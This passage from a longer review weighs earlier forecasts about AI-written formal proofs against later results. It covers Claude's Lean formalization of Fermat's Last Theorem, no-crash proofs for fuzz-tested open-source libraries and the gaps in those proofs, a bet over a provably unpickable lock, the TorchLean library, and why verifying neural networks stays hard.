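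One commenter on the post expected the plan to need at least a five-to-ten-year Manhattan Project, even with powerful AI assistance. The commenter agreed that AI could automate much of the work, but was more worried about changing programmers' habits and upgrading physical infrastructure. Omohundro replied that programmers would not need to learn formal verification. They would only need to see that it mattered and have AI do it. But he suspected the big shifts would not come until AI had caused disasters.

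### Proving theorems at PhD level

The forecast about theorem proving came true on time. In *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), published on September 4, Anthropic presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which its model Claude had written. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995 that ran to 129 pages. Turning it into something a computer can check is an enormous job, because every step has to be explicit, including steps in the earlier mathematics that Wiles relied on. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard started a multi-year community project to do this in 2024.

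Claude finished in 11 days, working largely on its own. It wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Hardly anyone with a PhD could do that so quickly, so the description "PhD level" now looks cautious.

Wiles had supplied the main ideas, so this work tested Claude's ability to fill in and formalize a known argument. Software verification needs much the same ability. Programmers usually have some idea of why their program works, and the hard part is turning that idea into thousands of steps that a checker will accept.

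### From 20 person-years to a few weeks

The operating-system kernel seL4 is the usual example of how much work those steps used to take. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C code took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, which is fewer than two lines of code per person per working day. Few organizations could afford this for anything but their most critical software.

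By November 2025, AI could do much of this work on test problems. In a second talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that when people supplied both a program and its specification, AI proved that the program met the specification 96% of the time, up from 68% a year earlier. In a harder task, which he called vericoding, AI was given only the specification and had to write both the program and the proof. It succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Dafny uses an SMT solver to fill in many proof steps automatically, which probably explains part of its lead.

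A success rate of 27% means that AI failed to deliver a program with a valid proof 73% of the time, not that 73% of the finished programs have bugs. The user knows which attempts failed because the checker rejects them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gave this as a central reason to expect AI to bring formal verification into mainstream use. A language model can "hallucinate nonsense" while searching for a proof and do no harm, since it just has to try again.

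The human work needed for proofs fell quickly in 2026. In February, Theorem, a company that builds AI for program verification, used AI to translate all 1,276 statements in a textbook from one proof language to another, and verified the translation. This took about two days of human work, compared with the 2.75 person-years the company estimated it would have taken by hand. In October, Anthropic and Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). The work took a few weeks. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reported that it produced about 900 times as many lines of proof as seL4 had needed.

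Tegmark also said in 2025 that his group was verifying Signal and that it would become the first formally verified messaging app. A year later, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code proved Signal's cryptographic library correct, according to TWiT.tv's *What Is Formal Code Verification and Why Does it Matter* (2026). A small team of people wrote precise specifications and the AI wrote the proofs, which cover the machine code that devices run. The library is only part of the app, but a bug in it can expose everybody's messages.

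These results bear out Tegmark's 2023 prediction about formal verification. It is too early to judge Kleppmann's. AI has made proofs much easier to produce, but mainstream use depends on ordinary developers asking for them.

### What the library proofs cover

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzz test feeds a library huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. Each test enters the library through a small piece of code, its entry point. Claude's proofs cover 239 of these entry points, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, and establish for each one that

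for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally

This rules out crashes, failed internal checks and memory errors such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Attackers often exploit memory errors to take over a computer. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

The team compiled the test and the library into instructions for RISC-V, a type of processor, and stated the test's expected outcome as a mathematical property of those instructions. Claude wrote a proof, and the core of the proof assistant Rocq checked it. A typical compiled program had about 18,000 instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

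When a proof failed because the code had a bug, Claude could fix the bug and try again. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was a memory error in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read XML files. In cases like this, the guarantee applies only to the corrected code.

The proofs also leave out a good deal:

- They don't cover parts of a library that no fuzz test reaches.
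- They assume that the program does one thing at a time, although many real programs run several threads at once.
- They rely on mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, with a fixed amount of memory.
- They apply to RISC-V instructions, while most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors.

People have begun to work on the last of these. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, described what he believed to be the first published proof covering everything a Linux process does while running an x86 program of a common type. Leip also pointed out that proving things about machine code instead of source code removes the need to trust the compiler.

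The biggest omission is that a program can give a wrong answer without crashing. For example, a login program that accepts every password still exits normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Somebody has to write those rules down before these bugs can be ruled out.

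This makes the comparison with seL4 less dramatic than it looks from the numbers. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires, which is a much stronger property than never crashing. But Claude has proved stronger properties too, including that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format matches the format's published standard. That was possible because engineers had already written the standard, which served as a specification, as the tables of advice did for the collision-avoidance networks.

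### A proof is about a model

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcomed AI-written proofs as a way to find bugs but warned that a successful run "doesn't yet answer" whether the code is correct. They argued that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modeling become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells help with both, but the argument is sound.

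*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes using Claude to write proofs about CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. Python has no precise written definition. Andrews and Zhang had Claude rewrite CPython's functions in Lean line by line, test each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then prove theorems about the copy. A second AI agent reviewed each function. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of the code worth checking.

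The theorems are about the Lean copies, so they apply to Python only if the copies are accurate. The evidence for that comes partly from testing, and a copy could match the original on every tested input and still differ on another. Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries leave a smaller gap between the proof and the program because they start from the compiled program, but they still depend on the models of the processor and Linux.

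### Vulnerabilities have not disappeared

The 2025 scenario did not happen. In October 2026, Anthropic still described most software as "riddled with bugs" that AI can easily find and exploit. On its public dashboard of the bugs it has found, Anthropic notes that open-source maintainers are receiving more security reports than before. Andrews and Zhang alone produced 418 bug reports about CPython, about 55 of which describe ways ordinary Python code can crash the program or corrupt its memory.

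Most of the reported bugs were there already, so more reports don't necessarily mean more bugs. The reports so far show that many bugs had gone undiscovered. If AI helps people find and fix bugs faster than they write new ones, the number of vulnerabilities should eventually fall.

Goldhaber and Omohundro were roughly right about the tools but much too optimistic about how quickly people would use them. AI-written proofs about real software arrived about a year later than in their scenario and covered 123 libraries, whereas the scenario had organizations submitting all their old code and getting back verified replacements. The commenter who worried about habits and infrastructure seems to have identified the slower step, although it will be years before anyone can score the five-to-ten-year estimate.

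The forecast about verified software in an afternoon is harder to judge. Tegmark's figures show that AI could already write some verified programs from a specification in 2025, and Claude has since written an interpreter for part of Python with a proof of its properties. But Goldhaber and Omohundro meant software that safely controls an industrial process, and accurately specifying that process could take far longer than an afternoon.

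### The unpickable lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of useful projects also included a "provably unpickable mechanical lock". Omohundro pointed out that a burglar can open many front doors with a bump key, a specially filed key that is inserted and tapped with a mallet. He proposed physically separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that an attacker could learn nothing about the correct key by probing the keyhole.

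Hatfield-Dodds thought that nobody would attempt this, or that the attempt would fail. He called the project "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet up to $10,000 at odds of up to ten to one. Omohundro declined, saying that he was arguing the projects should happen, not that they would. Goldhaber accepted. They agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless somebody has produced a formally verified design for a mechanical lock, with a proof that nobody can pick it mechanically, and has made at least three matching copies.
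- If the lock exists, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds.
- If it is unclear whether anyone made the lock, or if no expert makes a credible attempt to pick it, each of them gives half his stake to charity.
- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the people trying to pick the lock can study it in advance.

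A member of the LessWrong team agreed to settle disputes, probably by a vote of the team. Goldhaber staked $1,000 against $10,000 from Hatfield-Dodds. If p is Goldhaber's chance of winning, he breaks even when

10,000 · p = 1,000 · (1 − p)

which gives p = 1/11, or about 9%.

Goldhaber later wrote that his probability had fallen below 10%, which is close to the break-even point. He had expected at least one relevant project combining physical and digital security to start within six months, but none did. He did not concede, because he was unsure how far AI alone might take such a project.

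Neither of them had reported a qualifying lock in the discussion by July 2026. The bet is still open in early December, but Hatfield-Dodds will win at the end of the month unless someone produces a verified design and three copies. An AI could perhaps write the proof in that time, but people would still have to build the locks.

If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried, the result will be weak evidence about whether such a lock is possible. It would still disappoint supporters, because a lock is far simpler than most of the physical systems they want to make provably safe. The discussion also showed that even a lock is hard to specify. One commenter asked whether an electronic key with pressure sensors and adjustable cuts would count as a pick. A proof that ignored such a device could be correct even if the device could open the lock.

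### A formal library for machine learning

Hatfield-Dodds also offered to bet against another project on the list, a library that would formally specify all the popular machine-learning methods and prove bounds on their behavior. He expected variation in GPUs and number formats to rule out nontrivial bounds. Nobody seems to have taken this bet, but in *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) built something close enough to the project to test his reasoning. Huan Zhang, who worked on CROWN and its successors, co-wrote the paper.

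TorchLean lets people define, train and run neural networks inside Lean. Normally, developers write a network in one program and convert it to another format for a verifier, and a mistake in the conversion can leave them with a proof about a different network from the one they run. In TorchLean, the network that runs and the network in the proof share one definition. That definition can use exact numbers, 32-bit numbers with rounding, or intervals, depending on what someone wants to prove.

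The library covers a wide range of methods, including attention, reinforcement learning and image generation by diffusion. The team also proved a general theorem that backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each parameter affects the loss during training, gives exactly the right derivatives for the kinds of networks the theorem covers.

The bounds on trained networks are much more modest. The team tried 30 problems from the annual competition's digit classifiers:

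| Method | Properties proved | Total time | Checked in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0 of 30 | 6 s | yes |
| CROWN | 6 of 30 | 23 s | yes |
| CROWN with adjustable slopes | 6 of 30 | 14 s | yes |
| α-CROWN on a CPU | 13 of 30 | 8 s | no |
| α-CROWN on a GPU | 13 of 30 | 8 s | no |

Lean can check an external program's result if the program supplies the bounds it used, but George and colleagues treat the result as unproved until Lean has checked it. Even the checked results seem to depend on the computer's ordinary fast arithmetic, which Lean cannot reason about. TorchLean contains an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic, but one step in designing a neural controller took 1,212 seconds with that model and about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python, a difference of some 80,000 times.

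The best certified result was for a classifier of tiny images of digits, with 64 pixels each. The checker confirmed local robustness for 318 of 360 test images, out of 349 that the classifier labeled correctly. But the classifier is linear, with only 650 parameters and no ReLUs. Suppose the correct label leads another label by m, and the weights for the two labels are w and v. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the smallest possible lead is exactly

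m − ε · (|w1 − v1| + … + |w64 − v64|)

so there is nothing to approximate and no case to split.

Hatfield-Dodds would probably have won a bet on the strict wording, since TorchLean doesn't prove useful bounds for all the popular methods. He was also right about the obstacle. TorchLean assumes, rather than proves, that GPU code matches its definitions, partly because the order of additions can vary. But TorchLean shows that people can formally specify a large part of modern machine learning and prove some nontrivial things about small models, which is more than his prediction suggested.

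### Why better provers have not removed the limits on networks

In 2024, Omohundro hoped that advanced AI theorem provers would find the true bounds on a network's output. AI provers have become far more capable since then, but they can prove a property only if it is true and has a proof short enough to find, store and check.

Many of the properties people want to verify are false, so no prover, however good, can prove them. These include at least 29 of the 200 properties in the 2025 competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark.

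Other properties may be true but have no short proof, although a false property can be disproved briefly with a counterexample. Verification is NP-complete, so if every true property of every ReLU network had a short, easily checked proof, the problem classes NP and co-NP would be the same. Most complexity theorists think they are different. If they are right, some true properties of some networks have only extremely long proofs, and a more intelligent prover could not find shorter ones.

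This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that proofs about trained networks have to be long. But when Gross and colleagues tried to write compact proofs about toy transformers, they had to choose between long proofs and weak guarantees because of unexplained noise in the weights.

Claude's proofs about software are also very long, but the structure of programs keeps their length manageable. A programmer writes a loop for a reason, and usually the same reason explains why the loop never reads past the end of the data. One argument can then cover every pass through the loop. Training does not give a network's weights reasons of this kind. A proof with one line for each combination of 100 undecided ReLUs would need about 10^30 lines, while the proofs for all 123 libraries came to 180 million. Tight bounds can rule out most of those combinations, but verifiers can't always compute such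 bounds.

AI provers could still help indirectly. They could look for tighter bounds that people have missed, or prove that a verifier's code is correct, which would prevent some of the false proofs in the competition. They could also check the certificates that verifiers produce, as TorchLean does with a conventional checker.

Tegmark would still rather have AI export what networks learn as verified code. In his 2025 talk, he conjectured that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of what they know. He pointed out that cats can't write code, while people can write down some of their knowledge. In 2023, he had suggested that most of a large language model's parameters store facts, so people could separate out the much smaller part that contains the algorithms and prove things about it.

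The success rates he reported measure how often AI can write a program from a precise specification, so they do not test either idea. Exporting knowledge means turning what a network has learned into code, often for tasks that nobody knows how to specify. The binary addition network is a real example, but for a task that people already knew how to do.
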